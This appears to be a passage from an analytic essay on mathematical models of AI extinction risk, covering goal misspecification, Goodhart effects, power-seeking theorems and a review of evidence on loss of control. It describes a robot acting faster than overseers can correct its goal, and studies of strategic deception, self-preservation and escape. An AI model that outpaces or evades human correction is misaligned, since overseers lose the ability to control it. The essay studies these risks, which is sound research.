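Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. A robot that has to leave y unchanged stops at (8, 2). People do better still if they can change the robot's goal. At (8, 2), they can tell it to increase y instead, then stop it at (5, 5), which has the highest possible value, 3.22. For this second remedy, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot wastes no resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can react. They add that it must not interfere with people's ability to change its goal.

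In the extinction argument, that last requirement isn't met, and the model can't test whether it would be. Models of the off switch can test this, but they don't include clean water. Suppose people need water to supervise the robot, and can no longer change its goal once y is below 1. If the robot moves half a unit from y to x between checks, people find the world at (8.5, 1.5) and can still intervene. If it moves one and a half units, they find the world at (9.5, 0.5), too late to intervene. A model of only incomplete goals or only oversight would miss this failure, because it arises from the connection between the two.

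Dividing the argument also creates the risk that the parts will not fit back together. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a goal is a function of attributes that the designer can name, so the difficulty of defining human concepts does not arise. For Krakovna and Kramar, a goal is any reward function that fits a system's training. A theorem about one kind of goal cannot supply a premise about the other unless someone shows how the two are related. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem also proves only that value falls, not that anyone dies.

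### Results that survive a change of model

Levins instead recommended studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. If they all give a similar result, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. He called such a result a robust theorem.

His example is the claim that species in uncertain environments evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two habitats, a model with a continuous range of environments and a model of a single gene. For contrast, he chose the claim that species which breed faster have smaller populations on average. This follows from the standard equation for growth in a habitat whose capacity K varies:

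dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Fast breeders recover more quickly when K rises, but in this equation they also crash more quickly when it falls. The result can reverse if predators remove a fixed share p of the population. With K constant, the population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which increases with r. If K is 1,000 and p is 0.1, the population settles at 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5.

Orzack and Sober objected that if all the models are false, their agreement does not make the result true. Levins replied that the models share a core, to which each modeller adds a variable part for convenience. If the core implies the result with every variable part, and those parts cover all the possibilities, then the core alone implies the result. In practice they never cover all the possibilities, but the more they cover, the more confident we should be that the core alone implies the result. We still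 need observations to show that the core is true.

The claim that pursuing an imperfect measure ends badly fails this test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the outcome depends on how often extreme errors occur, but they assumed that the size of the error is independent of the true goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and work through two cases.

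In one model, the goal and the error both follow bell curves. If the goal's variance is 4, the error's is 1, and the two are unrelated, the true goal averages about 0.8 of the measured score among cases where that score is very high. Selecting for higher scores therefore keeps improving the outcome. A moderate relationship between goal and error changes the 0.8 figure but not the conclusion.

In the other case, extreme errors are more common and occur mostly where the true goal is low. Suppose that the goal averages 1 overall and that errors above 100 occur once in 10,000 cases. If someone selects only cases that score above 100, the goal averages about 0.0001 among them. If the errors were unrelated to the goal, the average would have stayed at about 1. Rarer errors make the outcome worse. If errors above 100 occur only once in a million cases, the average falls to about 0.000001. Earlier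 work had found the opposite, that the harm grows when extreme errors are more common.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) instead vary the method of optimisation. One method trains a language model with a penalty for departing from its original behaviour, and the other simply selects answers that score above a threshold. Under both, the true value can rise without limit if extreme errors in the score are rare and errors are unrelated to quality, but common extreme errors can cancel the benefit. They call a result "catastrophic" if it is no better than without optimisation, which is much less severe than extinction. They also tested two of the programs that score answers during training and found little sign of extreme errors, though they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality.

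Extreme errors matter in all of these models, but optimisation does harm in only some of them. Anyone who cites one to support the extinction argument therefore needs to show that its assumptions about errors fit the AI system in question.

Results about keeping options open are more consistent across models. Turner and colleagues use rewards in a Markov decision process, Tarsney uses lotteries in decision trees, and Gallow uses complete histories of the world, yet all three find some tendency to prefer having more choices later. All three also draw the agent's goals at random. Their agreement therefore makes it more credible that random goals favour keeping options open, but it is not evidence about whether training produces goals that resemble random ones.

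### Experiments in unsolvable environments

When nobody can solve an environment, researchers can still put an AI system in it and watch. If the robot gets out of the chalk circle, they learn that the circle can fail, but even if it stays inside, a more capable robot might still get out, because nobody has proved what the best strategy is.

The evidence so far has further limits. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three reviewers rated each study on whether it measured the intended property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its findings would hold in real use. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold in real use.

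The reviewers judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They gave six of the eight properties the same verdict. The evidence was mixed on autonomous replication and slightly negative on situational awareness, meaning a system's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. The reviewers think they probably included too many striking positive findings, since such studies attract more attention. They also covered only systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

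Some of these gaps will close as researchers build more realistic tests. But Uuk and colleagues think responsible research may never produce strong evidence about the most dangerous properties in real use, because a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape human control would have to give it a chance to escape. The shutdown experiments described earlier avoided this danger by using harmless tasks, so they provide little evidence about emergencies.

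### Whether AI can do the mathematics

Whether a model can be solved depends on who is doing the mathematics, and AI systems have begun to prove theorems that human experts had not. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that, in November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The proofs show that, over ordinary numbers, no method can compute the permanent of a matrix, a quantity defined much like the determinant, using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix.

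We can only infer what this means for models of AI risk. If AI can settle a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than four decades, the limit on how complicated a solvable model can be has probably moved, and AI may now be able to analyze some environments too complicated for human mathematicians. AI could also make Levins's remedy much easier to apply. A theorist who has proved a result under one set of assumptions could ask a system to prove or refute it under hundreds of others, to find out which assumptions the result depends on.

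Better provers will not remove every obstacle, because some problems are hard for any prover. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP establish that one particular calculation has no efficient method of this kind. A prover also needs a precise statement to work on, and the informal argument doesn't contain one. Someone has to decide what counts as a goal, a restriction or a human being, and an AI system that proposes definitions can choose badly, as people can. Checking the proof by computer removes the need to trust the system that wrote it, but doesn't show whether the definitions match what people meant.

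Above all, a proof doesn't make a model accurate. Alice could have had a flawless proof that her rocket hits a stationary Moon. Computers improved enormously after 1966 and made many more equations solvable, yet in 1993 Levins observed that very large models of ecosystems, epidemics and the world economy had not made conspicuously more precise predictions than simpler ones. The parameters were still hard to measure, and in many models added complexity made the outcome more sensitive to them. Likewise, the growth model of AI research is already easy to solve, but people disagree about the value of r.

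### Which assumptions to add

If theorists can't get the assumptions from stronger mathematics, they have to look elsewhere. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad criticizes the theorems and draws two lessons for this search.

One option is to define power more carefully. The argument concludes that AI systems would take power from humanity, but power in Turner and colleagues' sense is useful even to an agent that wants to save whales. "Disempowerment" is just as ambiguous. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings of it and argues that much of what they cover could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Thorstad therefore wants theorists to define power-seeking and then show how, in that sense, it would lead to permanent disempowerment.

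Thorstad calls the other lesson "nothing from nothing". He thinks his own objections and Gallow's results show that nobody can derive a dangerous kind of power-seeking without more substantial assumptions about the agents, such as how they are trained. Many people have presented the argument as needing almost no assumptions about what AI systems are like.

In Levins's terms, this means giving up some generality for realism. A theorem about systems trained in one way would not apply to every possible mind, and it might become obsolete when training methods changed. But the practical question is about the systems a few companies are building now, often with similar methods, so a narrower theorem could still cover most of the cases that matter. It would also be easier to refute, because researchers could check its assumptions against real training runs.
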